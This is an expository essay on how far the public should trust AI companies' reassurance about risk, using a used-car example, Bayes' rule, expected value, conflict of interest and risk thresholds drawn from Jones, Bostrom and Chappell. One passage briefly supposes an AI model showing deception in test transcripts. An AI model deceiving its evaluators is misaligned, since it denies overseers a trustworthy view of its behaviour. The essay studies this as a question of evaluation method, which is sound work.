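# How to weigh reassurance about AI risk from people who would bear less of the harm

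## The question and the concepts it needs

People who say a technology is safe often gain from its use, and many of them would bear only a small part of the harm if they were wrong. Companies that build artificial intelligence are in this position when they tell the public how dangerous their systems are. How far should the public discount what they say? Philosophers, statisticians and medical ethicists have each worked out part of an answer, mostly without considering AI, and the main ideas are easier to see in a smaller example.

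Suppose the seller of a used car tells a buyer that the brakes are fine. The seller wants the money and will never ride in the car again. The buyer can't take the brakes apart to check, and so has to decide how much weight to give the seller's word. The buyer would be foolish to treat it like a mechanic's certificate, and about as foolish to conclude that the brakes must be bad, since most used cars have working brakes and their sellers want money too.

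In this report, the *reassurer* is the person or body that says a risk is small or acceptable. The *listener*, who may be one buyer or the whole public, must decide how much of that claim to believe and what to do about it.

A listener who can check an argument should judge the argument and ignore the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers listeners who can't check it, and gives an example of why the speaker then matters. A driver rests in a parked car with eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing vehicle. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on seeing that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, even though the descriptions haven't changed.

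Goldman lists five things a layperson can go on when experts disagree: the arguments themselves, the number of other experts on each side, ratings and credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman suspects that track records are the best of these, while interests are often among the easiest to find out. So a listener who discounts reassurance only because the speaker has an interest in giving it has probably relied on the most accessible evidence and neglected better evidence.

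### Three questions about the brakes

The car example raises three questions, though people arguing over reassurance tend to treat them as one, whether the thing is safe. The first is how likely the brakes are to fail. The second is whether the buyer should take the car, given that probability. The third is whether the seller must show that the brakes work or the buyer must show that they don't.

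The answer to one of these questions may not settle the others. A buyer may think the brakes are very probably fine and still refuse the car, because even a small chance of a crash outweighs a modest bargain. A seller may have told the truth and still owe the buyer an inspection certificate, if local rules require one. And a buyer who fails to prove that the brakes are faulty has not learned that they work, because perhaps nobody has inspected them.

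The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, separates the first two questions in its account of risk management. Assessors determine the level of risk, then compare it with criteria for what is acceptable. Somebody has to choose those criteria, because they can't be determined by measuring the risk more carefully.

The question about proof matters most when evidence is missing. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most do not publicly acknowledge any. An outsider can't tell a company that manages its risks well but keeps quiet about it from one that does nothing. To decide how to treat that silence, a regulator needs a *burden of proof*, a rule that sets which side must produce evidence, to what standard, and what happens if it doesn't.

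### Putting numbers on belief and action

For the question of probability, the standard tool is Bayes' rule, which tells a listener how much to change a belief on receiving new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% chance of bad brakes is odds of 1 to 19. The rule then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

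The *likelihood ratio* here is the probability of the seller's statement if the brakes are bad, divided by its probability if they are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes it as the degree to which a hypothesis predicts the evidence better than its negation does.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of cars of this age and price have bad brakes, and that "the brakes are fine" is what 90% of sellers with good brakes say and 45% of sellers with bad brakes say, while the rest of the sellers with bad brakes admit the problem or change the subject. The likelihood ratio is 45 divided by 90, or one half. The odds of bad brakes therefore fall from 1:19 to 1:38, which is a probability of 1 in 39, or about 2.6%. The seller's statement is some evidence of good brakes, even though nearly half of the sellers with bad brakes would have said the same thing.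 If *all* sellers said it, whatever the state of their brakes, the ratio would be 1 and the probability of bad brakes would stay at 5%.

Two buyers may start from different odds because one knows the model's reputation and the other doesn't. They can still agree on the ratio, and then they know that they disagree only about the starting odds, not about this particular seller.

Whether the buyer should take the car at 2.6% depends on what the buyer stands to gain and lose. The usual way to combine these with the probability is *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the buyer gains $1,000 if the brakes hold and loses $50,000 if they fail, with injury crudely converted into money.

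(38/39 × $1,000) − (1/39 × $50,000) ≈ $974 − $1,282 = −$308

Buying is a bad bet. It was a much worse one before the seller spoke, when the chance of faulty brakes was 5% and the same calculation gave −$1,550. The buyer can give the seller's word considerable weight, put the chance of sound brakes above 97%, and still be right to refuse.

The seller also comes out $1,000 ahead if the brakes hold, but would lose only $2,000 if they fail, from an angry buyer and perhaps a small claim. With the same probability of failure, the seller's expected gain is about $923. Each person has a *threshold probability*, the probability of harm above which going ahead is a bad bet for that person, and the seller's is far higher than the buyer's.

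If a $100 inspection would catch bad brakes every time, the buyer has a third option, which is to pay for one and walk away if it finds a fault. That plan is worth about $874, much more than either refusing the car or buying it on the seller's word. A doubtful reassurance is often a reason to get better evidence rather than to expect the worst.

Money stands in here for *utility*, which decision theorists prefer to use. Utility is a number for how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it, and small differences in it can change which choice is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it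 has 4. If those values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Two walkers could therefore accept the same forecast and rank the outcomes in the same order, but still be right to make opposite choices.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rivals to expected utility, calls expected utility the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion among the main challenges to it. A buyer who fears the crash more than these calculations assume would have even more reason to refuse.

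### Conflict of interest and insulation

The standard definition of "conflict of interest" comes from medical ethics, where the term describes a situation, though people often use it to accuse an opponent. The political theorist Dennis Thompson defined it in 1993 as conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare, "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest", such as financial gain. Spevick (2003) quotes the definition in full in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine adopted a slightly different wording, which refers to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence rather than a tendency towards it. That wording appears in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*.

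In the committee's account, a conflict of interest exists whether or not the secondary interest sways anyone. A surgeon who holds shares in an implant maker has a conflict when recommending that implant, even if the recommendation is perfect. Saying so is a judgment about the surgeon's situation, not their character. The secondary interest is usually respectable in itself, and may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. Policies concentrate on money mainly because it is easier to measure and regulate fairly.

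Professionals sometimes reply that critics should examine their motives or the decision itself, not their finances. The committee answers that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would intrude on many people. Many of the people affected by a decision can't judge it, and those who can may not be able to until the damage has happened.

Strictly speaking, a person has a conflict of interest only when money could sway them from a duty to serve some other purpose. The car seller has an interest but no conflict, because nobody expects a private seller to look after the buyer. A mechanic who inspects the car for the buyer and secretly takes a commission from the seller has a conflict of interest. So does a researcher who judges whether an AI model is safe to release and owns shares in the company that wants to release it.

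*Insulation* is anything that makes the reassurer's expected loss smaller, relative to expected gain, than the listener's. The seller is insulated because he won't be riding in the car. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system used to make intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product.

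A reassurer can have a conflict of interest without being insulated from the harm, or the reverse. If the mechanic with the commission will also ride to work in the car every morning, there is a conflict but very little insulation. An example that Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, helps show the reverse. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and carries an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Buying it may be sensible for a rich man but not for a pauper, because the loss would ruin the pauper and barely affect the rich man. Suppose the rich man, in good faith and with no stake in the sale, tells the pauper that the ticket is a fine bet. He has no conflict of interest, but following his advice could still ruin the pauper.

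### Lying, bias and different stakes

When a seller's claim that "the brakes are fine" misleads a buyer, one possibility is that the seller is lying and has heard the grinding noise but keeps quiet about it. Penalties can help here, and so can demanding the service records, because a liar knows something that others might uncover.

Those penalties do much less against sincere bias. A sincerely biased seller wants the car to be sound, remembers the good journeys, blames the noise on wet weather and never gets round to checking. Goldman points out that interests can distort an expert's opinions and make them less likely to be accurate "even if sincere", and the Institute of Medicine's committee cites research suggesting that influence can work without the person noticing. Such a seller would swear under oath that the brakes work and would pass any test of honesty, so the buyer needs somebody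 else to inspect them, preferably somebody who doesn't care whether the sale goes through.

Sometimes nobody has made a mistake. The seller may put the chance of failure at 2.6%, as the buyer does, and honestly regard that as fine, as the seller's own calculation would suggest. Some people would accept the same risk for themselves, and do drive on brakes like that. An inspector who confirmed the 2.6% would not resolve this disagreement. It helps to ask the reassurer for a probability instead of a verdict, and then to work out the decision using the listener's own gains and losses. With AI that may be hard to do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' published safety frameworks typically set no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A listener who hears that a risk is "acceptable" may have no way of telling how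 large the speaker thinks it is.

All three sellers sound alike to the listener, and a real seller may be a mixture of them. A large company almost certainly is, since its people know different things and have different things to lose. The listener can often make progress without working out which kind of seller is speaking, because an independent inspection guards against both lies and bias, and a numerical estimate given with its reasons lets listeners weigh the risk by what they themselves could lose.

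The question is especially acute for AI because much of the expertise and data about the danger sits inside the companies that profit from the technology. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025, of which industry produced 87 and academia one. The leading developers also have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear the risks of outcomes they can do little to scrutinise or contest. The companies have also been telling outsiders less, and the average score on a transparency index that Stanford HAI reports fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

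## How a smaller share of the harm changes what counts as safe enough

At a 2.6% chance of bad brakes, buying the car was a bad bet for the buyer and a good one for the seller. A short formula shows where each of them should change their mind. Let *B* be what a person gains by going ahead if no harm comes of it, and *L* what the same person loses if harm does come, both measured against what would have happened if they had held back. If the probability of harm is *p*, going ahead has a positive expected value when

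(1 − p) × B > p × L

Collecting the terms that contain p gives B > p × (B + L), and so

p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. With the stakes given earlier, the buyer's threshold is 1,000/51,000, or about 2%, and the seller's is 1,000/3,000, or about 33%. If the true chance of failure is between those two figures, the seller can honestly recommend a car that the buyer ought to refuse.

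Only the ratio of B to L matters, so doubling the gain has the same effect as halving the loss. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) describes a skater who thinks the ice on a lake has a 20% chance of breaking. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the threshold is 50%, and the skater should go. If the skater can't swim, and drowning is a hundred times as bad as skating is good, the threshold drops to about 1%, and the skater should stay off the same ice. A gambler could respond by betting less, but a skater can't, since "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way".

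### Four kinds of insulation

Insulation reduces a person's loss (L) or increases their benefit (B). In an invented example, a project has a gain of 10 and a loss of 1,000 for somebody who bears all the consequences.

| Situation | B | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insulation | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Nine tenths of the harm falls on others | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| The harm comes in 30 years, discounted at 5% a year | 10 | 231 | 4.1% |
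| The person can't lose more than 50 | 10 | 50 | 16.7% |
| The private gain is ten times larger | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |

These effects compound. Someone who bears a tenth of the harm and also collects ten times the gain has a threshold of 50%.

Delay insulates people from harm even if they aren't impatient, because by the time it appears they may have retired, and it may be hard to trace to anything they did. Losses are also often capped, either by statute or because the person has nothing more to lose. A corporate manager who loses money, for example, goes without a bonus but doesn't pay a negative one. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) give the example of American corporate managers between 2000 and 2010, who took home more than $400 billion while stock market investors lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash or treasury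 bills.

Being insulated from the harm doesn't make a person reckless. A surgeon doesn't die when the patient does, but a good surgeon decides whether to operate by weighing the patient's gains and losses. We would not want surgeons to operate only when they would take the same risk themselves for a surgeon's fee. The listener therefore needs to know whose B and L a reassurer used to judge the risk "safe".

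### Hidden risk and skin in the game

Someone whose losses are capped has a reason to accept too much risk, and may also have a reason to hide it. Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and Sandis, a philosopher, show this with a simple model. An agent, such as a fund manager, takes a fixed share of the profit in each good period, pays nothing back in a bad one, and is out of the game once a bad one comes. If F is the probability of a good period, the agent's expected pay over a long career is roughly

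share × average profit in a good period × F / (1 − F)

The last part, F / (1 − F), is the expected number of good periods before the first bad one. The formula doesn't include the size of the eventual loss, so the agent does best by making losses rare, even if that makes them enormous.

Suppose one strategy earns 10 in 80% of years and loses 10 in the other 20%. The clients gain 6 a year on average, and a manager who is paid a tenth of the profits can expect four good years, and total pay of 4, before the first loss. A second strategy earns 10 in 98% of years and loses 1,000 in the other 2%. The clients lose about 10 a year on average, but the manager can expect 49 good years, and total pay of 49, before the first loss. The second strategy has about a two in three chance of going twenty years without a loss.

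Clients who go by a track record here will probably choose the wrong manager, although Goldman suspected that track records were a layperson's best guide to experts. Success also tends to attract more money. Taleb and Sandis calculate that when the chance of a good period is 90%, letting the sum at stake grow by about 35% a period multiplies the agent's expected reward roughly eightyfold. An AI company that gains users and investment with each successful release is in a somewhat similar position, even if nobody there means to hide anything. If each release carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, a thousand releases would carry a 63% chance of at least one disaster, so a threshold has to apply to the whole course of action and not to each step.

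Their remedy is the rule of thumb that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage. They trace it to the code of Hammurabi, under which a builder was to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. In milder versions, cooks eat their own food and helicopter mechanics take random flights in the machines they repair. Risking money or reputation can also count as exposure, provided the person can't shift the blame.

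Exposure to harm is supposed to work in two ways. It gives people a reason to be careful, and it gradually removes those who are careless or incompetent, as crashes take bad drivers off the road. But people can be exposed to a danger without knowing how great it is. A builder who will sleep in the house he is building has a strong reason to make it sound, but he may not know that the clay beneath it will shift. Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and then take *more* risk, and they call their rule requiring exposure necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The chemist Thomas Midgley accepted some exposure when he inhaled the vapour of a leaded-petrol additive in front of reporters, but that didn't show the additive was safe. The physicists who judged that a particle collider couldn't destroy the Earth lived on it themselves,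 which is a good reason to trust their motives but doesn't show that their calculations were right.

The rule is even weaker for the largest risks people attribute to AI. Crashes improve the standard of driving because other drivers survive and can learn from them, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Exposure to a danger also deters people only as far as they believe in it. An executive who thinks there is no chance of catastrophe expects to lose nothing, even if they would share fully in the harm.

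### "They would die too"

If AI caused human extinction, the people who run AI companies and their children would die with everyone else. This answers the charge that they are insulated because the harm would fall on somebody else, but it doesn't address B.

People who would lose equally from extinction can still have different thresholds for acceptable risk, because they stand to gain different amounts. Suppose L is 1,000 for everyone. An ordinary person might gain 1 from having advanced AI arrive early, while an executive who gets wealth, power and a place in history from it gains 50. The ordinary person's threshold is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the executive's is 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. If both put the chance of extinction at 1%, the executive can sincerely call that acceptable and be willing to bet their own life on it, even though it is about ten times the ordinary person's threshold.

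The reply does limit what self-interest can explain. To accept an even chance of extinction, the executive would need a B of 1,000, which means valuing the private gain as much as everything death would take away, and few people do. A critic who thinks the odds are that bad, and that the executives are carrying on anyway, should suspect that the executives disagree with the critic about the odds. But the reply covers only extinction. Executives may escape other harms, such as losing a job to automation or money to an AI-assisted fraud.

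Competition can raise the executive's threshold further, because B and L are measured against what happens if the person holds back. Suppose the executive believes that rivals will create a 10% chance of catastrophe whatever this company does, and that joining in would raise it to 11%. Only the extra percentage point counts against joining, so the expected loss is 10, while the expected gain is 89% of 50, or 44.5. The executive should therefore go ahead, even though the total risk is more than twice the 4.8% threshold. For the ordinary person, whose gain is 1, the expected loss from the company joining in still exceeds the expected gain. Several companies could each reason this way and together create the danger that they all take as given.

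### Wealth, age and attitude to risk

How large could B reasonably be? In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. The highest acceptable risk in the paper's main model is

1 − (value of the future without AI / value of the future if AI succeeds)

This is again B / (B + L), where the loss L is the whole value of the ordinary future and B is what successful AI would add to it.

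The answer depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption is worth the same. At 2, the value of a life has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. On Jones's scale, an average American life today is worth 6, and the same life with infinite wealth would be worth only 7. So B is 1, L is 6, and the threshold for a gamble on infinite wealth is one in seven, or 14%. Jones's figure is half of that, 7.1%, because people who refuse the gamble still get the 2% annual growth that would have happened anyway.

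For the less extravagant prospect of 10% growth a year, Jones finds these cutoffs:

| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is and how much growth it would bring could therefore have thresholds of 35% and 2%, only because extra money loses its value faster for one of them. Better medicine matters so much in this model because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Jones presents the models as a way to see which assumptions most affect the answer, and another of them shows how much a small change in the risk can matter. In that model, if using AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, someone with a coefficient of 1 should run it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, but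 if the risk is 2% a year, the same person should switch it off at once.

Jones also points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor ones. With a coefficient of 2 and no background growth, someone who consumes half the American average has a threshold of 29% for infinite wealth. Someone who consumes a hundred times the average already has 6.99 out of a possible 7, so their threshold is only 0.14%. This counts against the idea that AI executives take risks with the world because they stand to make billions. If they wanted only money, they should be among the most cautious people. The figure of 50 used above makes sense only if it mostly represents other things, such as fame, power, or the hope of a much longer life.

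The hope of a longer life is central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He considers how superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would affect people alive now, leaving future generations aside. Suppose these people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years of life. Then B is 1,360 years, L is 40, and the threshold is 97%. If B were only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

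Age matters more when the gain is modest. If superintelligence would add 20 years of life, a person with 5 years left could accept a risk of death of up to 80%, while someone with 60 years left could accept up to 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure, though an old person who cares about a grandchild may prefer to wait.

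The 97% comes from treating each year of life as equally valuable, which most people don't seem to do. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although the possible gain in years equals the possible loss. The paper's later models account for this, and their results favor somewhat more caution. A deeper problem is that the calculation averages over everyone. By the same calculation, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the remaining 4% then lived for 1,400 years, because 4% of 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Bostrom doesn't recommend such a launch and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. But an average doesn't show who gains and who dies, so we can't use it to check whether the people who choose the risk are the ones who bear it.

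### The threshold inside the word "safe"

Reassurers often call a thing safe without giving a probability that a listener could compare with a threshold. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that a scientist who accepts any such claim makes a value judgement. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. In a passage that Jeffrey quotes, Rudner says that how strong it must be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". An inspector might have equally good evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus and that a batch of ball bearings for roller skates has no defects, and still be right to pass the ball bearings and reject the vaccine.

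Jeffrey agreed about the vaccine but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, scientists should report probabilities instead. Nobody can say how bad it would be to wrongly accept a hypothesis until they know what it will be used for. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and evidence good enough for the monkeys might not be good enough for the children. People with different things at stake will use a general scientific finding to make many different decisions, so no single standard of "strong enough" could suit them all. The same is true of an AI model that one customer uses to draft letters and another uses to run laboratory equipment.

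Rudner had anticipated this move, and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that 2% is the right figure. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that being 2% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about that confidence. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is expressing a belief, and needn't also have accepted that 30% is the right figure.

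In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, the philosopher of science Heather Douglas gives an answer that is harder to rebut, because it concerns the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. They must decide whether a blurred patch on a slide is a tumour, which data to throw out and which statistical model to use. Each choice can lead to a false alarm or false reassurance, and Douglas thinks a responsible scientist considers the consequences of both errors. Someone testing an AI model faces the same problem when a transcript could show either deception or confusion. If the tester counts every such case as confusion, the reported percentage of deceptive transcripts will be lower, and nobody who sees only the percentage will know why. But Douglas doesn't let values replace evidence. The expense of a false alarm may affect how much evidence a tester demands, but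 it is no reason to think the model is safe.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Jeffrey's advice still seems right but incomplete for reassurers. A listener who is given a probability should also ask how the reassurer handled the doubtful cases.

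### Caution when nobody knows the probability

Often there is no agreed probability to report. *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a name to one bad way of coping with this, which is to reason that we have no idea how AI will turn out and therefore it will be fine. Someone who has no idea how it will turn out can't be confident that the danger is below 0.1%, or below 4.8% either. (Nor can they be confident that it's above.)

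Richard Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, builds a deliberately minimal argument on this point. Chappell, a philosopher, had noticed colleagues dismissing AI risk without making clear whether they thought the risk negligible or thought it right to ignore a risk that wasn't. The argument has four premises:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, since nothing rules it out in principle and we shouldn't assume that politics or society will prevent it. Nobody can be confident that it is more than ten years away, and a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five.
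2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if progress is gradual, people could credibly lose control of their future bit by bit.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count.

Chappell concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If its arrival carried a one-in-ten chance of extinction, the combined probability would be 0.1%, which is the ordinary person's threshold in the earlier example. Those figures alone therefore wouldn't justify halting AI development, and Chappell leaves open what form the precautions should take.

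Investigation can be worthwhile at much lower probabilities than a halt, just as the $100 brake inspection was worth more than walking away. A precaution that costs C and removes a fraction *f* of the danger is worthwhile when p exceeds C / (f × L). A commenter under Chappell's post argued that AI safety research mostly pursues side issues, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. If that were right, *f* would be close to zero, and the research would be a waste at almost any level of danger. Chappell admitted he didn't know enough about the research to answer.

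The same commenter put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1%, and said most progress in AI came from scaling up old ideas. Chappell had a better reply to this. The odds for an arbitrary decade don't apply to one in which AI has surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. To deny even a 1% chance, the commenter needs to be very sure that current methods won't lead to superintelligence, which is a much stronger claim than saying they probably won't.

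### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

As L grows, B / (B + L) shrinks towards zero, so it seems that anyone could forbid anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic to torture more people than have ever lived. However improbable the threat, the stranger can add victims until the expected loss exceeds the contents of the wallet.

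Chappell prefers to respond by lowering the probability of the threat as the claimed stakes rise. If a threat to a trillion people is at most a thousandth as credible as a threat to a billion, the mugger gains nothing by claiming more victims. This stops the mugging, but applying it to every large risk without looking at the evidence would be dishonest. Chappell finds the stakes of human extinction much more credible than the mugger's.

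The earlier thresholds don't depend on astronomical numbers. The 0.1% came from an L of 1,000 for one person, who may care only about their own life. And people insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, without feeling that they are giving tiny probabilities too much weight.

Giving weight to the far future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. Jones compares two ways of discounting the future, assuming that AI produces infinite wealth and risk aversion is 2. If AI doesn't improve health, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

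A related mistake is to start believing that something is likely because we are acting on a small chance of it. Jeffrey observes that Pascal's wager, the argument that it is in our interest to act as if God exists even if this is improbable, supports committing to a line of action, not believing that God exists. Similarly, a person who takes precautions against a 1% risk of catastrophe should still think that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

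### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence can also kill people, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might be able to cure much of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares AI development to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without treatment, and may do better to wait a while for a more skilful surgeon.

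Bostrom's basic timing model makes this precise. Each year of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by some fraction, but some of the people who would have benefited die in the meantime. If each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by a tenth and people have 40 years left on average, the best time to launch is when the risk is down to about 19%. At that point, another year's work would take roughly two percentage points off the risk, but about 2.5% of people would die during the year, four fifths of whom would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel. The best wait is about nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and about eight months if it starts at 20%.

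The stopping point depends on how many years a person has left. Under the same formula, it is a risk of about 65% for someone with 5 years left and about 13% for someone with 60. So listeners don't share a single threshold that they can compare with the reassurer's. Although the same launch will affect them all, a dying patient may reasonably accept a greater risk than any executive would, while a healthy student may want to refuse a risk that the executive finds acceptable.

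Some critics reject this approach altogether. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* said the paper assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that the view it examines is not the one he would endorse all things considered, but might be one component of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He gives his age as 58, so he has a more personal interest in early cures than a student would.

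Even if we accept the objection from delay, it rarely supports launching as fast as possible. Bostrom's fuller models often favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years while researchers study the actual system. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or into the military. An extension of Jones's model, *The AI Dilemma*, initially had an error in its code for the best length of pause. In the corrected version, pausing was worthwhile for some settings.

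B includes only the benefits that would be lost by holding back, so it depends on which AI the patient is waiting for. Bostrom allows that specialised or less advanced systems might produce effective treatments for ageing by themselves. He estimates that if people became confident that such treatments would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths from waiting 50 years for superintelligence than from waiting 10 years now.

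## What an interested party's word is worth as evidence

To compare a danger with a threshold, a listener needs some idea of how probable the danger is, and the people best placed to estimate that would often profit from a low figure. Their word is still worth something, but how much depends on how often they would say the same thing if the danger were real.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A neutral expert calls such products safe in 90% of the cases where they are safe and in 20% of the cases where they are dangerous. Somebody who profits from the sale calls them safe in 99.5% of safe cases and 90% of dangerous ones. Whenever either of them doesn't say "safe", they give a warning. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities of danger:

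| Speaker | After "safe" | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 2.4% | 47% |
| Interested party | 9.1% | 69% |

Of 10,000 such products, 1,000 are dangerous and 9,000 are safe. The interested party says "safe" about 900 of the dangerous ones and 8,955 of the safe ones, so a product they call safe has a 900 in 9,855 (9.1%) chance of being dangerous. The likelihood ratio of their endorsement is 0.90, compared with 0.22 for the neutral expert's.

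Discounting the interested party's reassurance therefore leaves the listener close to their original 10% estimate of danger. If the speaker would say "safe" about every product, the estimate stays at exactly 10%. It should rise above 10% only if the listener thinks the speaker says "safe" more often about dangerous products than about safe ones.

An interested party's reassurance can sometimes be evidence of danger. If a restaurant puts up a sign saying there are no rats in the kitchen, diners may reasonably start to worry, because restaurants without rats rarely think of putting up such a sign. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, describe a similar reversal in politics, where negative information about a candidate can strengthen a rational voter's good opinion. But a reversal requires a specific reason why people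 make the claim more often when it is false. A profit motive alone isn't such a reason, because a seller with a safe product wants to call it safe just as much as a seller with an unsafe one.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* begins from the principle that a rational person can't expect new information to push their beliefs in any particular direction. Here the interested party says "safe" 98.55% of the time, which slightly lowers the listener's probability of harm, and warns 1.45% of the time, which raises it a lot. The weighted average is still 10%. So to be consistent, a listener who would be alarmed by a company's warning has to be at least slightly reassured when the company says "safe" instead.

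If ten interested parties all said "safe" and had reached their views independently, the listener could apply the ratio of 0.90 ten times, and the probability of danger would fall to 3.9%. But if they are all repeating one company's report, the other nine add no evidence. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and the listener can't tell where from the number of parties alone.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

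The interested party's warning moved the listener to 69%, further than the neutral expert's did. The neutral expert warns about one safe product in ten, and the interested party about one in two hundred. A *statement against interest* is one that disadvantages the speaker, so it is hard to explain by self-interest.

This can make a biased adviser more useful than a neutral one. Suppose a listener will go ahead unless the chance of danger is above 50%. The neutral expert can't change that decision, because the listener would go ahead at either 2.4% or 47%, but a warning from the interested party would stop them. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, shows more generally that under certain reasonable conditions, a rational political decision maker should seek out advisers who share their leaning, even if biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice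 is a good thing*, applies the idea to three foreign policy decisions, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

A cautious listener who accepts a risk of at most 5% can go ahead if the neutral expert says "safe", but should refuse whatever the interested party says, because that party's "safe" still leaves the risk at 9.1%. The reassurance is evidence of safety, but it is too weak to change this listener's decision.

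The argument requires the listener to know which way the adviser leans and roughly how far, and its result is sensitive to both. Suppose the interested party also gains from sounding the alarm, perhaps by attracting attention or burdening a competitor, and so warns against 5% of safe products instead of 0.5%. A warning then raises the probability of danger only to 18%. Before giving extra weight to a statement against interest, such as a warning from an AI executive, the listener should check that it really is against the speaker's interest.

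### What an honest "safe enough" reveals

Those figures were calculated as if "safe" meant the same thing to everybody, but an honest speaker usually applies their own threshold. The executive described earlier had a threshold of 4.8%, while an ordinary person's was about 0.1%. Suppose the executive has studied the risk carefully, and the listener, who hasn't, thinks the executive's estimate is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1%, 4% or 20%. The listener's expected probability is the average of the four, about 6.3%. If the executive sincerely says the technology is safe enough, the listener can rule out 20%, and the average of the remaining three is 1.7%.

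The listener has every reason to believe the executive here, and the fall from 6.3% to 1.7% is large. But 1.7% is seventeen times the ordinary person's threshold, so the listener should still say no.

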